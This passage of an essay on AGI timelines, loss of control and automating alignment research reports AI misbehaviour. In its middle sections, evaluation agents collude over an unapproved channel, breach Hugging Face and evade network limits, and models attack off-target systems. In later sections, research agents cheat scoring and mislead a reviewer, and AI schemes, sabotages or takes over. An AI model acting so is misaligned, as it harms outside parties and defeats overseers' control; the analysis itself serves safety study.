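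Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, was less cautious and declared on 6 September that AGI had arrived. Fortune (2026) reports that he credited 100,000 of Nvidia's chips, after deleting an earlier post that put the number at 300,000. He had already made the same announcement in March, according to Fortune's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (2026). A funder who relied on his announcements to set a deadline would therefore have had two different dates, almost six months apart.

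The psychologist Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* reports that Marcus also complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Without a definition, there was little besides the possible incentive to judge the claim by, and an incentive does not make a claim false.

Marcus did not dispute that Astra was a good model. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, on a physics forum, gleem quotes a post in which Marcus calls it "pretty impressive" and says that several reports suggest a genuine advance. He objected to the word "general". In February, an essay in *Nature* had argued that existing AI counted as AGI. Marcus replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims mistake high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, for flexibility in the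 real world.

### What the ARC-AGI-3 scores measured

The main benchmark in the September claims was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out its goal and rules, and plan a way to win. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two sets of results because the foundation ran Astra with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model, which controls what the model remembers between requests and which tools it can use.

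| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness also kept Astra's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long conversations. Memory made much more difference than reasoning effort. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 percentage points higher with the second harness and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort.

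Many reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent, which is still eight times Sol's score. OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in July, before Astra was public. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) described how Sol couldn't get past the first level of one game in that harness but solved all six levels when it could retain its reasoning. Nvidia later built a harness with which Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model older than Astra, went from 30.2 per cent to clearing every level. If a near-perfect score with a tailored harness proved AGI, Opus 5 would qualify too.

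ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With OpenAI's context management, Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected this kind of efficiency to keep separating people from AI. People were still much cheaper, at roughly 13 dollars per game attempted. Astra's best run on the standard harness cost 26,098 dollars, which would pay for about 2,000 human attempts, far more than the number of games in the set.

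The games are weaker evidence about "any skill" because they have fixed rules and definite goals, and most real work does not. ARC Prize therefore declined to call Astra AGI. It had already warned, when it launched the benchmark, that a perfect score would not prove AGI. But if passing the benchmark cannot confirm AGI, the benchmark is of little use for determining when AGI arrives. The foundation is already considering what to test next, including whether AI can improve itself.

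Other measurements shifted within days. Astra at first scored no higher than the model it replaced, and five points below Anthropic's Fable 5.1, on the general index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The firm then made the index harder, and by 7 September Astra and Fable 5.1 shared first place, according to its announcement of version 4.3. OpenAI also changed five figures in its launch post after publishing it. For example, it changed Astra's reported rate of invented answers from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent, then back to 4.2 per cent.

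### How the definition moves the date

The consultancy Forrester concluded that AGI had arrived under a definition it wrote in August 2025, which requires software to pursue goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating, and building its own tools. During the games, Astra wrote small programs that nobody had asked for. It also learned as it played, but lost what it had learned when the run ended. For collaboration, Forrester's first stage requires only that a system clarify its goals in conversation, which Forrester says today's models already do, though unreliably. Forrester deserves credit for setting its criteria in advance, but they are easy to meet.

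Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, including Marcus, proposed a stricter definition the same year. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult and scores AI in ten equally weighted areas of cognition. GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, scored a little under 60 per cent overall and almost nothing for storing new long-term memories. Lasting memory makes up a tenth of the total score, whereas Forrester counted Astra as AGI without it.

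Forecasts of when general intelligence will arrive depend on how it is defined. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus listed a date of August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which has to pass harder tests. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a much stricter definition, which requires AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), it reported a median expert date of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. The institute has also said that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

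Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, an essay from March 2026, collects further forecasts, including those of Daniel Kokotajlo, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI:

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Weakly general AI | 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | AI as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |
| Patel | AI that learns any white-collar job as easily as a person does | 2032 |
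| Metaculus | First general AI system | 2032 |
| Ord | AI able to take over the world and doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress | 2038 |
| Erdil | Full automation of remote work | 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | AI better than leading professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |

Definitions explain only part of the spread in dates. Kokotajlo's condition looks at least as demanding as Erdil's, yet his date is 15 years earlier because he expects faster progress. The two Metaculus questions isolate the effect of the definition better, since each has nearly 2,000 forecasters on the same site. The harder tests alone seem to add about four years. A four-year research programme that starts in late 2026 would finish two years after the first date and two years before the second.

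Each forecast also covers a wide range. Kokotajlo's single most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27 per cent chance that the kind of AI he is forecasting will exist by then. His 80 per cent interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050.

Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. From the valley, hikers can see that their route passes through it, so they pack a rope. Up close, they find a faint haze that slowly thickens, and they can't say which step took them inside. In March, he thought it was already "a bit misty". On this view, the concept of AGI is useful for planning ten years ahead but becomes less useful as AGI gets closer, which is when people most need to know whether a deadline has passed.

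### Whether anything changes when AGI arrives

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a more radical view in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), arguing that an announcement of AGI would give businesses, governments and safety researchers no reason to do anything differently. If AGI were as momentous as people believe, they say, it should be obvious when someone had built it. They expect no sudden change at any level of capability, because companies need years to reorganise their work around a new technology. They also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to do.

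The events of September mostly fit this argument. OpenAI slowed the release of Astra and kept its strongest hacking abilities from most users because of a narrow capability. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the company's "critical" level for cybersecurity, which means it could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Brockman could leave the question of AGI to users because none of these safeguards depended on the answer.

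Narayanan and Kapoor also conclude that there is no critical point beyond which people can no longer stay in control. One uneventful announcement is poor evidence for that. Their distinction between capability and power is sound as long as people decide what a system may do, but a system might gain access that nobody gave it. OpenAI's agents had done this on a small scale in July.

A contract can give AGI an official date. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, because some of Microsoft's rights depended on it at the time. The panel would still have to choose among the definitions of AGI. Its verdict would settle what the companies owed each other, but it would not change what the AI could do or whether people could correct it.

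Toby Ord has changed markers. His 2014 essay on timing used surveys about human-level AI. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he instead forecast when AI would be capable enough to take over the world if it wanted to, which he called "the deadline for alignment". His median is 2038, and his 80 per cent interval runs from three to a hundred years after the interview, but he can't rule out that such AI will arrive within nine months.

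Ord identifies several mistakes in discussions of timelines, including using the same word for very different things, treating the current benchmark as the last one, and assuming that capabilities arrive together. The last criticism may apply to his own threshold. In *Broad Timelines* he first describes transformative AI as AI that could take over, *or* has made half of all people permanently unemployable, *or* has doubled the rate of technological progress, but for his forecast he requires the ability to take over *and* the doubling. If AI could take over in 2034 but the rate of progress doubled only in 2040, the first definition would date transformative AI to 2034 and the second to 2040, six years after the deadline for alignment.

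Ord gives a reason to expect such a gap. He compares a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who still has to apply for entry-level jobs. It would lack the experience, relationships and trust that senior work requires, and acquiring them might take between six months and 20 years, depending on the job. He therefore thinks AI could be extraordinarily intelligent for years before it transformed the economy.

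Ord thinks slow projects can still be worthwhile. A five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 per cent of its expected value because AI could arrive first. But if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good as a quick one, it would still do five times as much after losing half its value.

### The breach at Hugging Face

Whether the July breach came before or after AGI depends on whose date for AGI one accepts, but what happened to human control is the same in each case. If Huang was right in March, an AGI already existed when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If AGI arrived with Astra, the attack came first. By Ord's threshold, AGI in the sense that matters for planning is probably still years away.

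The agents were taking part in an evaluation of their hacking skills. The evaluation organisation METR investigated the incident and published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* in August 2026. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the evaluation was scored.

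The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible and move to contain them until 20 July, nine days after the attack began. For most of that time, the people with the authority to stop the agents did not know they needed to.

Joe Carlsmith had suggested preventing AI agents from communicating unmonitored, so that they could not combine their strength. The breach shows how this can fail even with agents that belong to one developer and run on its own evaluation. Nothing suggests that the agents were trying to overpower people, so the breach did not test whether such agents could.

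OpenAI's response included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for the deployment of its latest models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In late September it paused training of its most capable models again, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported.

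OpenAI also used the breach to improve its models. It built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's launch post, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Alignment research after a recoverable failure should look like this, but the result covers only one kind of situation, which OpenAI already knew about. Astra did worse than Sol in simulations that Britain's AI Security Institute ran with the cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* reports that a pre-release version of Astra attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, against 6.3 per cent for Sol.

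Astra was also harder to monitor. Axios reports that OpenAI acknowledged this and called it serious, but thought Astra still struggled to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks. Astra was the first model that OpenAI trained with significant supervision by other models. A developer can therefore fix a known failure while becoming less able to detect new ones.

### Deviation, bounded loss and strict loss

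Whether the July breach counts as a loss of control depends on how large and lasting the loss has to be. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research rank deviation, which causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain, below bounded and strict loss of control. People can still contain a bounded loss of control, but not a strict one.

The scale has two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people are affected and how badly they suffer. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes stopping the AI system from doing more damage and halting the process it has already started. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes in mid-fall, which doesn't require standing the fallen ones back up.

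To find out which events people call loss of control, they reviewed 130 works. In these they found 40 scenarios that fitted an existing definition, 12 of which were concrete enough for an estimate of their economic cost. Stix and colleagues converted each cost into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

The boundary between deviation and bounded loss is a cost of about $1.4 billion, which gives a score of 62. This figure is the American government's threshold for calling a cyberattack on data a national-level event, adjusted for inflation. The least costly of the 12 scenarios costs about $30 billion and scores 71. Eight scenarios are bounded, and the other four end in extinction.

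The Hugging Face breach was almost certainly a deviation on this scale. If it cost $100 million, a high figure for a three-day intrusion at one company, it would score 54. It would need to have cost 14 times as much to reach the boundary. A deviation doesn't justify predicting human extinction, though Stix and colleagues accept that some deviations may be early warnings of something worse.

The breach also exposes a weakness in the scale. Because persistence is hard to estimate, Stix and colleagues used the same figure for it as for severity, so every scenario lies on the diagonal of their graph. This works when more persistent harm also costs more, but it can't represent a failure that costs little and goes unrecognised for nine days. Such a failure may be better evidence of whether people could stop a serious one. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure and that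 loss of control can be a "creeping problem", with no identifiable moment when people lose control.

IST's *Q&A* describes a scale with five levels of severity. Levels 3 and 4 differ in whether people can, at least in theory, reverse what is happening. At level 3 they can still intervene and correct course. At level 4, according to IST, that ability starts to break down, and there may be active concealment, real harm, or a system that works against its own safety mechanisms. The July breach has features of both levels. The agents harmed an outside company and got around their isolation, yet OpenAI could still stop them once it knew. Reversibility is the better guide for the critical period, because people can sometimes still stop a system that resists its safeguards.

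### Definitions that allow recovery

Laws and official reports give different answers about July. Stix and colleagues compare a number of definitions. They include the European Union's Code of Practice, a bill introduced by the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the International AI Safety Report, and the Gladstone Action Plan (2024), a set of proposals for American policy. Applied to the breach, they give these results:

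| Definition | Main condition | Can people recover? | Does the breach qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Among other things, a system operates beyond its intended scope | Yes | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Yes | Only on a literal reading |
| International AI Safety Report | AI operates outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it | Only with great difficulty, if at all | No |
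| Gladstone Action Plan | AI escapes all human efforts to contain its impact | No | No |

Read literally, the European definition of loss of control covers incidents from well before 2026. One coding agent deleted a company's database after its user had told it to change nothing. OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. Stix and colleagues think the Code's drafters did not intend to include such cases. The Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, which must have a significant impact on the European market and be able to spread widely. The Hugging Face breach is a harder case because many developers depend on the company, but a short intrusion probably does not meet that standard either.

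A broad definition of loss of control makes sense for reporting. California's Senate Bill 53 counts loss of control among the incidents that developers must identify and report, and a report is most useful while people can still act on it. The same definition would make a poor end marker, because a deleted database would have ended the critical period. A narrow definition, which counts only a loss that rules out recovery, identifies an event that would end the period, but an authority that waited for proof would be too late to do anything. Lawmakers therefore need the broad definition and planners need the narrow one. The statement that "control was lost in July" is true only under the broad definition.

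### Living with a state of vulnerability

People could be in great danger before any loss of control that meets the stricter definitions. Stix and colleagues call this a state of vulnerability. In this state, at least one highly advanced AI system has, or could acquire, enough capability, resources and access that a single trigger could realistically cause a bounded or strict loss of control. The trigger might be misalignment or an ordinary malfunction.

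Society could enter this state if people deliberately give capable systems wide powers over important work, or if the systems extend their own access beyond what anyone authorised. The agents in July extended their own access, but this does not show that society is already vulnerable in Apollo's sense, which would require that a similar failure could cause damage above the 1.4-billion-dollar boundary.

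The state resembles Carlsmith's decisive strategic advantage, because both depend on what AI could do. But it requires much less, since even a bounded loss would be enough, so it would probably begin earlier. It also doesn't require AI to have goals. A software fault in a system that runs a power grid could cause a bounded loss.

Stix and colleagues argue that once society is vulnerable, a loss of control either never happens or eventually happens unless countermeasures prevent it. The first outcome would require every relevant system to work without a serious fault for its whole service life. They consider this highly implausible, because no complex technology has met that standard, and impossible to verify in advance. In the second case, loss of control may be "suspended", meaning that the conditions for it exist but nothing has triggered it yet. Every change in the systems, their uses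 or their access brings another chance of triggering it.

They therefore recommend delaying the state of vulnerability for as long as possible and, if it comes, preventing loss of control indefinitely. Developers and governments would limit AI systems' access and permissions, test and monitor them, refuse some uses altogether, and keep emergency plans ready. In the July evaluation, for example, each agent needed access to its practice targets but not to the other agents or an outside company. Developers can remove such unnecessary access without knowing whether a model is aligned.

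"Indefinitely" is a demanding requirement. If the chance of a loss of control were 1 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one would be about 61 per cent over 50 years (0.99⁵⁰) and about 37 per cent over 100 years. At that rate, a loss would eventually be almost certain.

But that conclusion assumes that the yearly risk stays the same. If it starts at 1 per cent and halves every decade, the probability that no loss ever happens is about 82 per cent. Stix and colleagues are right that the absence of incidents cannot prove safety, but a loss is not inevitable if people can keep reducing the risk quickly enough. People would need to make improvements that last from one generation of AI to the next, and keep making them after the first system capable of causing a catastrophe arrives.

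## Ending the period by success: handing alignment research to AI

Human alignment work would no longer be necessary if people could trust AI systems to continue it. The critical period would then end successfully with a handover, and each generation of AI would work out how to align the next. Before the deadline, researchers would only need to learn how to build AI that they have good reason to trust and that can work out how to align a superintelligence, which is a smaller task than working that out themselves.

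In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith calls such AI an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he adapts from the researcher Jan Leike. It safely performs every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. Carlsmith argues that building it is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build an alignment MVP, and would probably align the superintelligence sooner with its help. They might also be able to build an alignment MVP but need its help to align a superintelligence.

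An alignment MVP would not by itself end human work on alignment. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the later stage at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or good. Until then, AI could do all the research at full speed while people read the results and intervened when they saw a problem. The critical period for human alignment work ends only at hand-off, which could come long after AI has become the better researcher. In EleutherAI's model, work shifts to AI gradually, with no single date for the transfer.

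People could also solve the alignment problem and never hand it off. In an essay on what solving it would mean, Carlsmith requires that no loss of control has occurred, and that someone has built superintelligent agents and can safely get their main benefits. He imagines people still trying to understand and shape events, with AI as a capable and honest assistant. He most values its help with the transition to advanced AI, including designing the next generation safely or reporting that nobody knows how to.

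### Why competence is not enough

A successful handover requires competent AI with trustworthy motives, enough time for it to do the work, and a way to check the results. Competence may be the easiest to get. Carlsmith expects that AI able to cause a loss of control would also be capable of top-level alignment research, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to align its own successors. If he is right, someone would probably have AI capable of doing the research before the catastrophe, but might still fail to get safe research out of it.

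If the AI is scheming, it could sabotage the research or deliberately underperform. Carlsmith thinks the first AI systems able to do this work may not scheme, especially if they arrive soon and resemble today's models. If they do scheme, developers might detect the scheming and correct it. As a last resort, developers could confine a scheming AI and use only work they could check very thoroughly, but Carlsmith finds this option frightening and would want it to be temporary.

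An AI that isn't scheming can also mislead people if its training rewards research that evaluators like, because it may learn to appeal to their biases. How closely people need to check its work depends on what they know about the AI. Carlsmith compares this to a detective who believes a suspect's detailed alibi, partly because she doubts that he could have invented it. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same alibi would be very weak evidence. The less people know about an AI's motives, the more they have to rely on checking its research directly.

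Even trustworthy AI researchers may not finish alignment research in time. Suppose the remaining problems would take human researchers 20 years, and AI can solve them ten times as fast, in two years. If AI becomes able to take over after one year, the research will finish a year too late unless developers slow down. Carlsmith therefore considers restraint extremely important even after alignment research has been automated. Developers would also have to give the research enough computing power and staff, and they have few examples of good alignment work to train AI on because the field is young.

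### Ten failures that researchers can measure

The best evidence that AI can do some of this work comes from an Anthropic study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The researchers chose ten problems that already had tests, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth) and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method and write it up before seeing any result, then train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.

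A separate program scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks, whose test questions the agents never saw. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed = (new score − original score)/(1 − original score)

A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 therefore closes 0.4 of the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 of the gap on three benchmarks, its overall score is the cube root of 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.2. A method that leaves even one benchmark unimproved has an overall score of zero. The program also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

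For all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also improved results on another benchmark hidden from the agents. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced the problem in simulated conversations too. But they did not eliminate the failures, and in follow-up runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23 to 29 per cent of the gap.

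Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, to devise methods for seven of the problems. Each had up to eight hours per idea. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and because the agents' figure was the best of about 150 scored attempts and so partly reflected luck. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

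A second comparison better shows how much guidance the agents need. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well. People had still decided which failures mattered and how to measure them. Chen and colleagues suggest that people keep making these decisions while agents search for promising methods, which people can then refine.

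One experiment came closer to a real handover between generations. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65 per cent on an audit of the ten failures, against 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8, which had received all of Anthropic's alignment training. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audit. Nobody tested whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

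A monitor also found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer that approved its plans. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as successes came from cheating. They warn that an agent more intent on its score could tamper with the scoring, and that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

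### Two questions without a score

The same model did much worse when it had no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and controlled. The other was how to detect when a model that analyses tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power and full internet access to write a paper on each. A researcher from each original study then reviewed the agent's paper.

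The agents did all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing faults on rented machines, but both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the human researchers' but dropped them after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The agents' own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying a new approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

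After several failed attempts to find a useful signal inside the model, the agent working on tables concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The same mistake would be especially dangerous in alignment research, where an AI might search a model for hidden goals, find none, and conclude that the model had none. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had misrepresented their results to make the papers look better, so good motives would not have prevented the mistake.

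Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. When they repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different set of tools, they saw most of the same problems, but developers have released stronger models since. The study is good evidence of what agents could do in mid-2026 but weak evidence of how long the limits will last.

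The score may not fully explain the difference between the two studies, because Anthropic's agents could also run many half-hour experiments and build on one another's results, while the agents in the other study had to produce a single finished paper. Neither study tested AI on questions whose answers experts cannot check. The original authors could tell that the agents' papers were bad, but a handover would require AI to answer questions on which even the best human reviewers might be wrong.

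Carlsmith distinguishes research by how people can evaluate it. Some research improves a number, as in Anthropic's study. Some is ordinary science, in which experiments gradually separate good explanations from bad ones. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or work on an overall safety strategy, people can evaluate an answer only by thinking and arguing about it before they have to act on it. He is fairly optimistic about automating research that experiments can test, and would use that research to find better ways of checking conceptual work. For example, developers could keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data and see whether physicists from other fields could reach those results with its help. If so, their way of working with the AI would deserve more trust on unanswered questions.

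### Convincing research that is wrong

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute are less optimistic in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026). They assume, for the sake of argument, that the AIs doing the research are not scheming. The research is meant to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next generation of AI is not scheming. Developers cannot measure this directly, because they cannot safely give a powerful AI the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does, so someone has to judge what indirect tests imply.

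People make such judgements badly too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's errors to be harder to find. Training rewards research that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. AI may also make mistakes that people don't think to look for. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

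Research can also mislead when every paper is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new AI is not scheming but rely on the same unproven assumption. As an invented example, suppose the chance of scheming is 50 per cent beforehand, and each result is twice as likely if the AI is not scheming. If the papers are independent, they multiply the odds that the AI is not scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1 per cent. If the last nine add nothing to the first, the odds are only 2 to 1 and the chance of scheming is still 33 per cent. A large volume of AI research could therefore make people much more confident that they are safe when their safety has barely improved.

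In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose the error, but in alignment, a developer that acts on an overconfident assessment may by then have deployed a misaligned AI. Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to make AI better at these judgements. Developers could train it on similar tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over, or they could break a hard judgement into easier parts. However, nobody can confirm that the skill has carried over without being able to judge the hard task, and existing techniques have no good way of combining the parts when the evidence overlaps. The Anthropic study does not refute these arguments about future systems, because its agents never had to decide whether a model was safe.

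### How a mistaken handover becomes permanent

A mistaken handover could be irrecoverable because people would rely on the AI for the evidence they need to discover the mistake. The AI would choose the tests for its successor and interpret the results. A scheming AI could design a successor to serve its own aims, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, but an honest but mistaken AI could also approve a dangerous one. In either case, the reports would be reassuring, so people would have little reason to take the work back while they still could.

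Handing power to AI also makes any later misbehaviour more effective. Carlsmith points out that AI can more easily sabotage a laboratory's security if it already does most of the security work. He uses "loss of control" only for cases where AI seeks power in ways that its users and developers did not intend, so a voluntary transfer of power does not count. By that definition, the loss of control could come years after the handover that led to it. The handover is the more useful date for planning alignment research, however, because it may be the last time that human researchers can correct the AI's course.

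The risk accumulates over generations of AI systems, as it does over Sam Marks's successive levels of capability, because each new system needs a safety assessment that could be wrong. Human work would therefore still be valuable after AI became much better at alignment research, as long as people could notice some of its mistakes.

People also need to know that the AI is trustworthy, and establishing that may take longer than making it trustworthy. Suppose AI becomes trustworthy in year 7, but people don't have convincing evidence of this until year 9. Handing over the research in year 6 would be a mistake, and handing it over in year 8 would work only by luck. The critical period for human work should therefore end no earlier than year 9, even though a historian might say that the problem was solved in year 7.

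### Whether to wait for better AI

If AI will do most alignment research, work done before such AI exists may seem to matter less. People who expect a slow takeoff often argue that time during the takeoff is worth more than time before it. Researchers could study very capable systems directly instead of guessing what they will be like, and use each generation to help align the next. Governments, which usually respond to technologies that already exist, would also have something concrete to regulate.

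Some people go further and conclude that AGI should come sooner. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that many at the company considered short timelines and a slow takeoff the safest combination. The reasoning is that only a few companies now lead the field, so they could coordinate more easily than a larger group could later. Unused computing power might also build up during a delay, which could make the eventual takeoff more sudden.

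Suppose that hurrying brings takeoff forward by two years and makes it six months longer. Hurrying is then worthwhile only if a month during takeoff is worth more than four months before it. But the speed of takeoff depends heavily on the technology, so a company that hurries is sure to lose time before takeoff and may not get a longer takeoff in return.

In *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes accepts that some safety work has to happen at the last moment, since nobody can check an AGI's code for errors before the code exists, but he denies that this is a reason to hurry toward AGI. He argues that reaching the final stage years earlier is like putting every alignment researcher into hibernation for those years and then waking them to do the same late work. They would do better to use those years and then do the late work as well. He also doubts that hurrying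 would make takeoff slower, because he thinks there is already plenty of computing power for a fast one once someone knows how to build AGI.

Byrnes also argues against saving effort for later. Researchers in the final stage will know more about AGI, but they will be under pressure from less careful developers, and hiring a hundred times as many people does not make everything go a hundred times as fast. New concepts may take years to develop and more years to win acceptance. Toby Ord made a similar point about research that must be done in sequence. Early findings can also influence which kind of AI developers build. A researcher who discovers in the final stage that the whole approach is wrong will have no time to start again. Even if a dangerous fault is obvious, the researcher may only hide it, for example by making a deceptive system better at not getting caught.

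A commenter on Byrnes's post made a better case for starting automated research early. If three companies lead the field and one concentrates on safety, about a third of automated research might go to alignment. If five less cautious competitors catch up over the next two years, the share might fall to an eighth. Alignment would then get three-eighths as much research from the same total. The commenter listed several assumptions behind this, including that AI short of AGI can do useful alignment research.

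The 2026 studies give that assumption some support and also show why early work matters. Anthropic's agents made quick progress because people had already spent years identifying the failures and building tests for them. Where such tests exist, it may make sense to leave more of the search for remedies to AI. Deciding what to test for, and what a good result would prove, still seems to be work for people to start now. Carlsmith hopes that building an alignment MVP will not require major conceptual advances, but he doesn't rule out that it will. If it does, people would have to make many of those advances before they had an AI they could trust to help.

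### A stable period

Writers at MIRI have discussed another successful ending, in which the acute risk period gives way to a stable one where AGI exists but nobody can destroy the world with it. Handing alignment research to AI makes human alignment work unnecessary, whereas a stable period removes the deadline for it, because no developer's mistake would be fatal to everyone.

Solving alignment and making the world stable could each happen without the other. Carlsmith notes that one developer might solve the alignment problem, in his sense, when a rogue AI from elsewhere was already loose or when less cautious rivals held most of the power. Help from that developer's superintelligence might then come too late. The world could also become stable before anyone had solved alignment, for instance if governments prevented everyone from building systems that could take over. The emergency would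 then be over, but alignment research would still be useful. People could continue it at human speed, and Ord's reasons for patience would apply again.

Stability also lasts only while someone maintains the safeguards, as does the indefinite prevention of loss of control that Stix and colleagues recommend. Carlsmith's definition of solving alignment does not include even a few decades of safety, partly because some ways of securing it would require a frightening amount of central control. A government that could stop anyone in the world from building dangerous AI could use the same power for other purposes.
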